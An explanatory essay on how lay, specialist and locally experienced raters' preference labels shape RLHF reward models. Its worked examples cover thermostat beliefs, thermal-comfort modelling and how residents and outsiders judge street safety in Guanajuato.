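# Lay and Expert Preference Labels for Specialised and Local Judgements

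## What preference labels are and what it means to call them biased

A preference label records which of two answers a person judged better. Some labels also record how much better, or allow for a tie. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems collect these labels in large numbers because people can often recognise a good answer even when they could not have specified it in advance. The people who judge the answers are called raters or annotators. Many are lay raters, who have no special training in the subject of the question and no special experience of any place it concerns.

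A rater's lack of specialist or local knowledge hardly matters for many questions, such as which of two birthday poems is funnier. It may matter a good deal when the question is whether two medicines are safe together, how to heat a draughty house, or which path to the station stays dry in winter. If lay raters consistently choose differently from people with that knowledge, a system trained on the lay raters' labels learns the lay choice.

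### From a choice to a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) divides into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, raters compare answers. Where several raters judged the same pair, developers combine their labels, for instance by majority vote. They then use the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

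Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe alongside blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is a brisk yes. Answer B asks which tablets and warns that some combinations can harm the kidneys. A rater picks one, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write the resulting record as (x, y₁, y₂, Z): the prompt, the two answers, and a label that is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 if not. The record has no field for who the rater was or what they knew. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the chatbot directly on such records without a reward model, but the labels contain the same errors.

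To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 0.4 gives about 60%, a lead of 1 about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so a score means nothing on its own. In training, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average penalty over the dataset.

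*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), a single number captures quality, the probability depends only on the gap between two such numbers, and the labels are independent of one another and of who the rater was.

The last assumption is the one that matters for comparing lay and expert labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows what it involves by deriving the Bradley-Terry formula. The derivation assumes that every answer has one fixed true score, and that each rater perceives that score plus a personal deviation and picks whichever answer looks higher. If the difference between a rater's two deviations follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, the formula follows exactly. The model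 therefore assumes that raters share one scale of quality and differ only in their random deviations from the true scores.

Now suppose the deviations do not centre on zero. The true scores put the cautious answer B ahead by 0.4, so about 60% of raters should choose it. But if the raters in a pool (a group recruited by the same rule) share a liking for brisk, confident answers that adds 0.8 to A's perceived score, the perceived gap becomes −0.4 and only about 40% choose B. The reward model cannot separate this liking from quality, so it learns that A is better, and more labels from the same pool only make it more certain of the wrong ranking.

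### Noise, systematic bias and different wants

A lay label can differ from an expert's for three quite separate reasons, and the remedy depends on which of them is at work.

Noise means errors that differ from rater to rater and shrink when many labels are averaged. People get tired, misread, or click the wrong box. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites an experiment in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Liu and colleagues model carelessness by assuming that a rater judges each pair properly with some fixed probability and otherwise guesses at random. If 80% of careful raters would choose B and raters are careful half the time, 65% of the labels favour B. Such guessing moves the split closer to even but does not reverse the majority.

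Lack of expertise can make labels noisy without biasing them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that RLHF methods treat all feedback as if it came from one teacher. They add a reliability term to the formula, which multiplies the gap between the options' scores. A teacher with zero reliability guesses, while one with high reliability almost always picks the better option. They then trained a simulated walking figure on comparisons from four simulated teachers, each reliable on a different part of the problem. The mean final reward was 259 when teachers were picked at random and 890 when every comparison went to the teacher most reliable on it. However, the program was given each teacher's reliability in advance, which nobody knows for real people, and all four teachers valued the same things. The experiment did not test a pool of teachers who confidently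 believe something false.

A pool of labellers has a systematic bias when its members share an error, because averaging their labels does not remove it. Examples would be a shared taste for brisk medical answers and the mistaken belief that setting the thermostat higher makes an ordinary on-off heating system warm a room faster.

The remaining possibility is that neither rater is mistaken and they want different things. A pharmacist may prefer an answer that names the interacting compounds, while a patient may prefer one in plain words. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) assigned one or more causes to each contested comparison in samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several labels per comparison. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors or garbled output played a part in only 14% and 24%.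 The researchers assigned the causes themselves, with moderate agreement when they checked one another, and they could have attributed a disagreement to taste because they overlooked a factual error. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement is mostly carelessness. The Bradley-Terry reward models that they trained nevertheless favoured one answer about as strongly on contested comparisons as on agreed ones.

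Pooling preference labels from people who want different things can do harm. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The researchers prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training on anonymous pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Borda count does not reflect how much each person gains or loses. In an invented example, eight of ten students each gain 1 point of benefit from the other content and two each lose 10 by missing the grant. The vote goes eight to two against the grant, although the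 losses total 20 and the gains 8.

Pairwise labels alone do not show which of these mechanisms produced them. A split of six to four could come from ten people who all lean slightly towards B, or from six who firmly want B and four who firmly want A. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assumes the second case, in which each rater has their own reward function and the Bradley-Terry formula describes only the randomness in that rater's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that, when raters differ in this way, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences behind them. Identifying that mix requires rankings of three or more answers.

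The same caution applies to comparisons between pools. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, the two pools picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. An item with a clear but opposite winner in each pool is a winner reversal. Jha rightly objects to treating raters as noisy instruments that all measure one quantity, but two labels per pool are very few. If every rater in both pools independently picked the better answer 80% of the time, with no ties, chance alone would produce reversals on about 11% of such comparisons. The 9.2% rate shows that the choice of pool changes many individual labels, but not that either pool has a systematic bias.

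### Biased relative to what

Labels are biased when they differ from a reference in a consistent direction, so a claim of bias has to name the reference. A reference label is the label against which others are scored. It can be an expert panel's verdict or a measured outcome, and for some questions it is neither.

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play, each with its own idea of a wrong label. They can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can hold authority, as a representative panel whose decision settles the matter. Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against a prospective rater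 if the rater agreed with them less than 75% of the time. By that standard, a rater who knows more pharmacology than the designers and contradicts them has made an error.

Coyne gives raters different roles for different questions. Whether a chatbot has a medication dosage right is a question of fact, and raters provide evidence about it. Whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music depends on community standards, so labels are measured against what the community thinks. A linguist whose labels differ from those of a representative lay pool would be the biased one. Whether the chatbot should sound excited or neutral is largely up to the company that makes it. On politically contested matters, Coyne favours giving a representative panel the authority to decide, so calling its labels biased can only mean that the panel fails to represent the public.

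Even on questions of fact, an expert's verdict is a proxy for the right answer. A dosage is right because of its effect on patients, and the judgement of a panel of pharmacists is good but imperfect evidence of that effect. Experts also disagree with one another, sometimes because they hold different clinical philosophies rather than through carelessness. Liu and colleagues note that a company that hires experts to check its raters must in turn find a way to assess the experts.

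### Two kinds of expert

"Expert" covers two kinds of rater, and a dataset may need either. A specialist rater has tested or certified skill in the subject, such as a pharmacist who knows which blood-pressure tablets interact with ibuprofen. A locally experienced rater knows a place or community from living or working there, such as a resident who knows that the underpass on the shortest route to the station floods after heavy rain. Neither can replace the other, because a pharmacist who has just moved to town, for example, is unlikely to know about the flooding.

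Specialists and locally experienced people can also disagree about the same material. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Patton and colleagues (2019) in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Both groups could be called experts, so someone buying a dataset of "expert labels" would not have known which group's judgements it contained. That evidence concerns language and may not carry over to judgements about flooded underpasses. Xu and Jurgens also warn against inferring an individual's judgement from a group identity. The same caution applies to postcodes, since someone who has lived in a town for years but always drives may know nothing about its footpaths.

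### The arithmetic of averaging

Developers often hope to make up for weak raters by hiring more of them. The case for this goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its conditions: two options, a majority vote, voters who judge independently, and voters who are each competent, which in the simplest version means right more than half the time. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If independent voters are each right less than half the time, that chance falls towards zero as the group grows.

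With 11 independent raters, the majority is right when at least 6 of them are. The binomial probability of this is about 75% if each rater is right 60% of the time, but about 25% if a shared misconception leaves each right only 40% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
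| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A real pool of raters is seldom wrong about everything. Suppose each lay rater is right 60% of the time on four-fifths of the questions in a dataset, and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a misconception misleads them. A single rater is right 56% of the time overall, a majority of 11 about 65%, and a majority of 101 about 79%. Adding more raters can't raise overall accuracy above 80%. Worse, a developer who watches only the overall figure sees steady improvement and misses that accuracy on the misconception questions falls from 40% to 2%.

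The rate of agreement between raters also doesn't show whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Two independent raters who are each right 60% of the time give the same label on 52% of questions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and so do two who are each right 40% of the time.

These calculations overstate the accuracy of large pools because they assume that raters err independently on any given question. A separate chapter, also titled *Jury Theorems*, calls that assumption "highly problematic". If eleven raters all repeat the same web page, for example, their majority vote is no more accurate than the answer of one rater who has read it.

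Adding a few experts does not necessarily make a majority vote reliable. Xu and Jurgens observe that the true experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks. For example, a panel might have three pharmacists who are each right 90% of the time and eight lay raters who are each right 40% of the time. If all votes count equally, the majority is right about 60% of the time, compared with 90% for a single pharmacist.

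## Deciding what the label should measure: the case of climate control

The builder of a dataset has to decide what each label should measure before recruiting raters, because a label can only be right or wrong relative to what it measures. For example, suppose a user complains that the bedroom is too cold at night and is advised to set the thermostat to 18°C. This advice depends on two judgements: that the user will be comfortable at 18°C, and that this setting will bring the room to 18°C at a reasonable cost.

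The occupant is the authority on her own comfort, so no engineer can correct her if she says she is still cold. But her beliefs don't change how much gas the boiler burns. A heating engineer can correct her about the boiler, and a thermometer and a gas meter can show that either of them is wrong. In Coyne's terms, the occupant has authority over the feeling, while raters who judge the action only supply evidence. A single label for the whole answer mixes her authority over the feeling with the raters' evidence about the action.

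No published study appears to have compared lay and specialist preference labels on AI answers about heating or cooling. The closest is *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026), in which participants treated a set of household energy data as their own and asked ChatGPT questions about it. It examines how people's knowledge affects their use of a chatbot, not which of two answers they prefer. The argument here therefore relies on building science about what people believe about thermostats and how well engineers can predict comfort.

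### What people believe a thermostat does

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two everyday beliefs about thermostats. People who hold the feedback theory think the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. The furnace runs at one constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but not hotter. People who hold the valve theory think the thermostat works like a tap or a gas burner, so a higher setting makes the heat flow faster. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory as wrong.

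Kempton inferred these theories from interviews in Michigan. He held exploratory conversations with 30 households, then eight longer interviews with 12 people about comfort and thermostats. He asked how the thermostat worked, what people would do in a cold house, and which other devices behaved the same way. One well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the thermostat to a car's accelerator, an electric mixer and a tap. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats, although he had a detailed theory of how they worked and used it daily.

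Kempton then looked at hourly records of thermostat settings from 26 townhouses in New Jersey. In one house, the setting changed when people would be waking, going to bed, or coming and going. In another, somebody changed it at least hourly whenever the household was awake, and over two years the settings ranged from 16 to 29°C. Someone who thought the heat needed constant balancing by hand would behave this way. But Kempton could not interview these families, and he conceded that an argument over the right temperature could produce the same record.

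His often-repeated estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory is a rough one. Two of his 12 informants gave the theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of the residents interviewed said a cold house would warm up quicker with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the share who would have turned the thermostat above the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which comparable situations the researchers had asked about first. This last result suggests that the items a rater has just seen can change how they label the next answer about heating.

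The belief also seems hard to change. Three people told Kempton they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of turning the thermostat up to heat the house faster. Bill worked out part of the feedback theory during his interview, but said seven months later that he had probably gone back to his old habits. These are anecdotes, but they give little reason to expect one line in the labelling instructions to correct the error.

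### Useful mistakes

Valve theorists' expectations about heating are often right in practice, and Kempton did not conclude that they manage it badly. They expect to have to turn the heat up in cold weather, which is sensible in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms too cold. They correctly expect a higher setting to use more fuel, although the reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. They also correctly expect a lower setting at night to save fuel.

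The feedback theory can mislead people on that last point. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no saving in turning the heating down at night, because the furnace would have to reheat the house by morning. He understood the thermostat but overlooked that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. Suppose a developer screens raters with a seed question (one with a known answer, placed among the others) about how a thermostat works. The screening would admit the husband, who prefers the wrong answer about night-time settings, and exclude a valve theorist, who prefers the right one. A screening question therefore has to test the judgement that the rater will make.

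The valve theory also has drawbacks. It encourages needless adjustment, and a person who turns the thermostat up high and forgets it wastes energy. Kempton thought it was still an open question whether to persuade people to abandon the theory, since they would lose their reason for turning the heating down at night, and that would waste far more energy than the occasional forgotten setting.

Later research suggests that the two-way division is too simple. Revell and Stanton (2014), in *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, examined British householders' ideas about their whole heating system as well as the thermostat. Some accounts of the thermostat matched the feedback theory, but others did not clearly fit the valve theory or any other published theory. People understood other controls as timers or simple switches. A British user with a boiler timer, a room thermostat and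 separate radiator valves may well hold a different theory about each, so sorting raters into valve and feedback groups would miss many of their mistakes.

A later trial ran for 12 months in 47 flats of a care home in the south of England. In *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022) recorded how residents set smart valves on their radiators. About a quarter (24.5%) hardly touched them. Another 49% changed the setting when the weather outside changed, which the researchers likened to the behaviour of people with a feedback theory. The remaining 26.5% followed strategies of their own, which the researchers attributed to a poor understanding of the controls.

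The trial recorded settings, not beliefs, so the 26.5% can't be read as a modern count of valve theorists. Its categories also don't match Kempton's well. Kempton thought that a person who held the *valve* theory would turn the heat up in cold weather, and that a feedback theorist would see no need to. The trial does show that many people use heating controls in ways their designers did not expect, but it gives no reliable figure for how many raters would choose a wrong answer about those controls.

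### The engineers' model of comfort

None of this means engineers should label everything. Their standard method for predicting how warm or cold people feel is the predicted mean vote (PMV). The Danish engineer Fanger developed it from experiments in climate chambers on 1,396 people, mostly of college age. It takes six inputs: air temperature, the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces, humidity, air speed, clothing, and how much heat the body is producing. The output is a number on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot).

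Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, tested the formula on a worldwide database of comfort surveys compiled under ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. In 56,771 records, they could compare the PMV with what the occupant had reported at the time. The two fell in the same category 34% of the time overall, and only 25% of the time in homes. Random guessing among the seven categories would be right 14% of the time. But about 41% of those occupants reported feeling neutral, so answering "neutral" every time, without using any of the six inputs, would have been more accurate than the formula.

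Fanger designed PMV to predict the average vote of a group, so Cheung and colleagues also compared the formula with average votes. Its predictions were still too extreme. Where it gave −2 (cool), their fitted line puts the average vote at about −0.7, closer to "slightly cool". Nearly three-quarters of the people in rooms that the formula rated cool or cold called the conditions acceptable. A simple model that used only air temperature did better on the same database. The clothing and activity figures in field surveys are often rough estimates, however, which may make the test unfair to the formula.

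More recently, Tartarini and Schiavon (2025) reached much the same result in *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models*, which tested the two versions of PMV that current standards use. Each version was right about a third of the time, and accuracy was 5% or lower for the categories warm, hot and cold. Tartarini and Schiavon advise using the formula only to judge whether a large group would find a room roughly neutral.

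They also found a problem with asking people how warm or cool they feel. Of the people who said they felt slightly warm, 68% wanted to be cooler, and 54% of those who felt slightly cool wanted to be warmer, although researchers commonly assume that somebody who feels slightly warm is content. Tartarini and Schiavon therefore recommend asking whether people would prefer to be warmer, cooler or neither. The comfort label in a preference dataset should likewise record what change, if any, the occupant wants, and a specialist's estimate is a poor substitute for asking the occupant.

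Lay raters cannot fill the gap either. A rater reading a stranger's message about a cold bedroom cannot feel the temperature there, and usually knows less about the room than the formula's six inputs would provide. Being a lay person gives a rater no authority over how someone else feels. If the user has said what temperature they want, raters should accept that and judge the answers against it.

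### Screening odd votes without deleting odd people

Occupants are the best judges of their own comfort, but they sometimes record it incorrectly. For example, the ASHRAE database includes people who reported feeling unacceptably cold and asked for the room to be cooler. A controller or reward model trained on such votes would learn the wrong preferences, so researchers have developed ways to detect these errors.

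In *The Squeaky Wheel*, Wang, Parkinson and colleagues used about 11,000 records in which people rated their sensation, comfort and preference, and how acceptable they found the conditions. For each record, their program finds the 10% of records with the most similar sensation and comfort ratings. It then fits a bell curve to the preference and acceptability ratings in those records, and flags the original record if its ratings would be improbable under that curve.

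This design protects people who feel unusually cold or warm at a given temperature, because the program compares people by how they feel and not by the thermometer. Someone who is cold at 24°C and wants more heat looks normal beside other people who are cold. The design protects minorities within such a group less well. In an example from Wang and colleagues, 90 of 100 people in similar conditions find those conditions acceptable and 10 do not. The calculated probability of a complaint is about 2%, so whether the program keeps those ten votes depends on the chosen threshold.

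Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating subjective data biases and model predictive uncertainties*, used association-rule mining to find combinations of answers that usually occur together. For example, people who are comfortable, find the conditions acceptable and want no change usually report a neutral sensation. The program calculates how common each combination is and how often the last answer occurs when the others do, then treats votes that break the common patterns as possible errors. After this filtering, the F1 score of models that predict people's votes, which penalises both false alarms and misses, improved by up to 5.53%.

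Nobody knows which votes were mistakes. Wang and colleagues judged their method by whether a model became better at predicting the remaining votes. But removing people who are hard to predict will improve that result even if they all meant what they said. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own gains. One of their examples of a contradictory response is a person who feels cold, is very comfortable, finds the conditions acceptable and would like it cooler still. That person could have made a mistake, or could like feeling cold.

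Some evidence suggests that such tastes are real. Cheung and colleagues found that in tropical, arid and continental climates, people who felt slightly cool, not neutral, were the least likely to call conditions unacceptable. A filter that assumes neutral is best would penalise them. *Are we adequately accounting for human factors* (2025) argues more broadly for studying variation between people instead of looking for "one size fits all" answers.

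A safer practice is to ask the person again when a vote is flagged, and to keep the vote if they repeat it. If asking again is impossible, the developer can train with and without the flagged votes and see whose predictions change. A large change for people from one climate or age group suggests that the filter is removing a preference, not just noise.

### Controllers that learn from occupants

Heating and cooling controllers can also learn from human feedback, and the better-designed ones already treat predicting comfort and choosing an action as separate problems. *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (Tekler, Lei and colleagues, 2023) used 1,563 votes for cooler, warmer or no change from 58 people in a test room in Singapore. A model learned from these votes at which temperatures each person would want no change. The controller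 then chose the temperature that suited the most people in a group of six. If several temperatures tied, it chose the highest, because a warmer setting needs less cooling.

To interrupt people less often, the program trained several models on different parts of the data and requested a vote only where their predictions differed most. This cut the number of votes needed by 31%. An estimated 98.3% of occupants were comfortable at the chosen settings, compared with 99.5% when the program used every vote. The building was a computer simulation, and for each request the program looked up a vote that a real participant had already given in similar conditions.

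The newest work of this kind models comfort more fully than earlier studies but does less to act on it. In *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset of 14 people who wore sensors for heart rate and skin temperature and voted for cooler, no change or warmer. They trained a separate model for each person. A second program then learned to recommend adjustments. It was rewarded when the model predicted "no change" after an adjustment and penalised for large or frequent changes.

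The accuracy of the personal models ranged from 39% to 93%, but the model that scored 93% had a kappa of zero, meaning that it agreed with its participant's votes no more than chance would produce. A model can have high accuracy and a kappa of zero if it nearly always predicts the person's usual vote. The dataset contained no indoor air temperatures, thermostat settings or energy use, so the researchers tested the recommendations in an artificial environment that stood in for a room. Their results concern what each person might want and do not show whether a real heating system could deliver it.

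Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Both controllers worked from measurements of temperature and electricity use rather than learning from votes, and the occupants reported when they were uncomfortable. Compared with a constant setting, the first controller saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy and the second saved 20.9%, but the margins of error were too wide to show which was better. The second controller kept the house cooler and drew three reports of discomfort. The comparison therefore needed both electricity measurements to show the savings and occupants' reports to show the discomfort.

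Evidence like this is scarce. Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of earlier published home trials of controllers of the second type, which learn by trial and error. For controllers built on language models, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviewed 15 papers and found that 12 relied on simulation alone. Two reported a trial with real occupants, which lasted about seven and a half weeks in one office. A developer who wants to use measured outcomes as reference labels for heating advice will find few existing ones.

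### A worked example: from 14°C to 20°C

This example is invented, and nobody has collected labels on it. A user writes: "My living room is at 14°C and I want it at 20°C as quickly as possible. What should I set the thermostat to?" Answer A recommends 28°C, then turning it down once the room is warm. Answer B recommends 20°C, because a higher setting will not heat the room any faster.

A lay rater who holds the valve theory will choose A, because it matches what they do at home and B seems to ignore the request for speed. A lay rater who holds the feedback theory will choose B. The majority vote therefore depends on how many raters hold each theory. If 25% of lay raters favour A, a majority of 11 independent raters will choose it about 3% of the time. If 62% favour A, as the Welsh interviews might suggest, a majority will choose it about 80% of the time. Real raters would also read B's explanation,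 which may persuade some of them to choose B.

A heating specialist who assumes an ordinary on-off boiler or furnace will choose B. If the heating warms the room by 3°C an hour, the room reaches 20°C after two hours at either setting, because the burner runs continuously until then. After that, the burner stops if the thermostat is set to 20°C, but at 28°C it keeps running until somebody remembers to turn it down.

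The specialist's choice depends on that assumption about the boiler, which the user's message does not support. The table gives the likely verdict for several systems, based on general heating practice, though individual products vary.

| Heating system | Effect of setting 28°C instead of 20°C | Specialist's likely advice |
|---|---|---|
| On-off boiler or furnace | No faster; overshoots if the user forgets | Set 20°C |
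| Boiler or heat pump that reduces its output near the target | May keep output high for longer, so the last degree or two can come sooner | Set somewhat above 20°C, then turn down |
| Heat pump with electric backup | May keep the backup heater on for longer, which can be faster but costs more | Depends on what the speed is worth to the user |
| Heated concrete floor | Stores heat that can carry the room well past 20°C hours later | Set 20°C and use a portable heater meanwhile |
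| Plug-in heater with a dial for power | More heat at once, because this dial really does act as a valve | Turn it up full, then down |

The Indiana house had the third of these systems, a heat pump with electric backup, so the complication is not unusual. Research on AI advice also covers it poorly. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* found no study that used a language model for the control, forecasting or fault detection of heat pumps.

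Kempton supplied a better defence of answer A than the valve theory. When the air in a cold house first reaches the right temperature, the person still feels chilly because the walls, furniture and their clothes are cold. A common approximation for still air is that the felt temperature is the average of the air temperature and the temperature of the surrounding surfaces. With air at 20°C and walls at 15°C, the room feels like 17.5°C, and the air would have to reach 25°C to make it feel like 20°C. Someone who sets the thermostat high for a while and then turns it down may therefore feel warm sooner, even with an on-off furnace. Kempton did not measure the size of the effect, and 28°C may be more than anyone needs. But a specialist who marks A as simply wrong has assumed that the user cares about the thermometer reading, when the user may only want to feel warm.

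### Splitting the question by authority

For questions of this kind, the example suggests choosing the label for each judgement an answer depends on by asking who or what could show a rater to be mistaken about it. If only the occupant could, the label should be the occupant's own statement or vote. If an instrument could, the label should be a measurement, or a specialist's verdict where nobody has measured. If the judgement is a trade-off, such as whether warming the room half an hour earlier is worth a larger bill, the people who will live in the room and pay the bill should make it, once a specialist has told them what each option would do.

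For the 14°C question, the rule gives four separate labels:

| What the label records | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Whether the user wants a reading of 20°C or to feel warm | The user |
| How long each setting takes and how much fuel it uses, for a named heating system | Measurement, or a heating specialist |
| Whether extra speed is worth extra cost | The user, given the specialist's figures |
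| Which answer is easier to follow | Lay raters |

The user's aim has to come first, because the specialist cannot judge an action without knowing what it is for. Developers should then remove answers whose recommended action would fail and use the remaining labels to choose among the rest. They should not add all four labels into one score, because an answer with bad advice about the boiler could then score well for being clear and friendly. For the same reason, any reliability weight (a number that sets how much a rater's label counts) should apply to only one part, and a test for systematic bias should compare pools on one part at a time.

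Splitting works best when the two answers differ in only one respect. If A is short and cheerful while B is long and technical, a specialist asked about the heating may still respond to the style. Developers can rewrite the pair so that the answers match in length and tone and differ only in the recommended setting. They can then collect labels on style using a different pair.

Some prompts, like this one, will lack a fact that the right action depends on. The specialist then needs the option to record "depends on the heating system" instead of picking a winner. The developer can add the heating system to the prompt and collect the label again, or add a third answer that asks the user what kind of heating they have.

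## Choosing raters who know the place

Several research teams have studied how much local experience changes people's judgements by showing the same photographs or posts to local people and outsiders and comparing their answers. Most of these studies asked people to rate one item at a time instead of choosing between two AI answers, so locals and outsiders whose ratings differ might still give the same preference labels.

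### Residents and outsiders looking at the same streets

*Insiders and Outsiders* (Santani, Ruiz-Correa and Gatica-Perez, 2017) compared how locals and outsiders rated 99 photographs of streets, alleys and squares in Guanajuato, Mexico. The historic city has about 170,000 people, attracts many tourists, and has problems with crime and street gangs. The locals were high-school students aged 16 to 18. About 95% were born in Guanajuato, and the rest had lived there for at least eight years. The outsiders were workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The comparison used ten ratings per photograph from each group, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

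| The place is... | Locals' average | Outsiders' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4.43 | 3.19 | +1.24 |
| Dirty | 4.33 | 3.25 | +1.08 |
| Interesting | 3.55 | 4.14 | −0.59 |
| Pretty | 3.47 | 3.25 | +0.22 |
| Preserved | 3.54 | 3.63 | −0.09 |
| Accessible | 4.16 | 4.13 | +0.03 |

Only the differences for dangerous, dirty and interesting were statistically significant. One photograph shows a pleasant-looking street that locals scored 5 for danger and outsiders scored 2. A member of the research team who lives in Guanajuato explained that the street is very close to a dangerous part of the city, which nobody could tell from the picture.

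Factors other than local knowledge could also explain these gaps. The students knew that the photographs showed Guanajuato, while the workers were not told the city. The students were also unpaid local teenagers, and the workers were paid adults in another country. Santani and colleagues suggest that the students may have called streets dirty because they expected better of their own city.

Crime figures for the city's neighbourhoods were not publicly available, so it is unclear which pool judged danger more accurately. This matters if the label is meant to record a visitor's chance of being robbed, but not if it is meant to record how residents see a street. Residents' opinions are only evidence of the chance of robbery, though probably better evidence than a stranger's impression of a photograph.

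A gap in ratings may also leave preferences unchanged. If locals scored every street 1.24 points more dangerous than outsiders did, the two pools would still agree on which of two streets was safer. The gap would matter if one answer recommended a walk down a particular street after dinner and the other recommended a taxi. It would also matter if it were larger for some streets than for others, as it was in Guanajuato. Locals rated 87% of the photographs as more dangerous than outsiders did, and the pools differed by more than three points on some images. Locals and outsiders would therefore probably disagree about which street was safer in some pairs.

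In *Who Sees What?*, Medina Rios, Ruiz-Correa and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,200 photographs from the Mexican cities of Guanajuato, León and Silao. This time they didn't tell the 120 local students or the 146 workers in the United States where the pictures came from. The students still rated the places as more dangerous (by 0.79 points), more polluted (0.50), dirtier (0.37), less interesting (0.85) and less pleasant (0.74) than the workers did. The gap therefore does not depend on naming the city, although some students may have recognised it. The gaps for danger and dirt were smaller than in the earlier study. Naming Guanajuato may have exaggerated them in that study, but the students and photographs were also different.

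The study also used "local" loosely. The students attended a school in Guanajuato but rated photographs from all three cities, so many were probably judging places where they had never lived.

### Why outsiders' labels are easier to predict

Medina Rios and colleagues then trained models to predict each pool's ratings from the photographs. For danger, their best model based on automatic image recognition explained 39% of the variation in the outsiders' scores but only 16% in the locals'. Models of this type predicted the outsiders' scores better than the locals' for all six qualities.

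A reward model is in a similar position, because it has to predict raters' choices from only the text of a question and its answers. A developer who compared two pools of raters by how well a reward model predicted their labels would tend to pick the outsiders. Outsiders' labels may be easier to predict because they rest on what anyone can see, while locals also use what they know about the street.

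However, disagreement among the locals explains much of the difference. Medina Rios and colleagues measured the reliability of each photograph's average rating on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a fresh set of raters from the same pool would reproduce the averages exactly. With five ratings per photograph, the reliability of the danger ratings was 0.62 for outsiders and 0.34 for locals. A model can explain at most roughly that share of the variation, since the rest comes from who happened to rate each picture. The model of the locals' ratings explained 0.16 out of a possible 0.34, or 47%. For outsiders the figure is 63%, or 51% if the scores used all ten ratings that the researchers collected per photograph. After this rough correction, the locals' view of danger looks only somewhat harder to predict than the outsiders'.

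More local ratings per item would reduce the noise. Matching the reliability of five outsiders' ratings of danger would take about 16 local ratings per photograph, according to the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard way to estimate how reliability grows with the number of raters. But averaging would also hide any real differences between groups of locals, so developers should look for those first. Developers should also test the reward model on labels from the pool whose judgement they want it to learn, whichever pool supplies the training labels.

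Models also learn local labels more easily when the input contains the facts that locals use. The students in this study recorded ten features of each photograph, including poor lighting, litter and vandalism. A model that used only these features explained 21% of the variation in the locals' pollution scores, compared with 8% for the image-recognition model. For dirt, the figures were 24% and 16%. The same students supplied both the features and the scores, which may explain part of the improvement.

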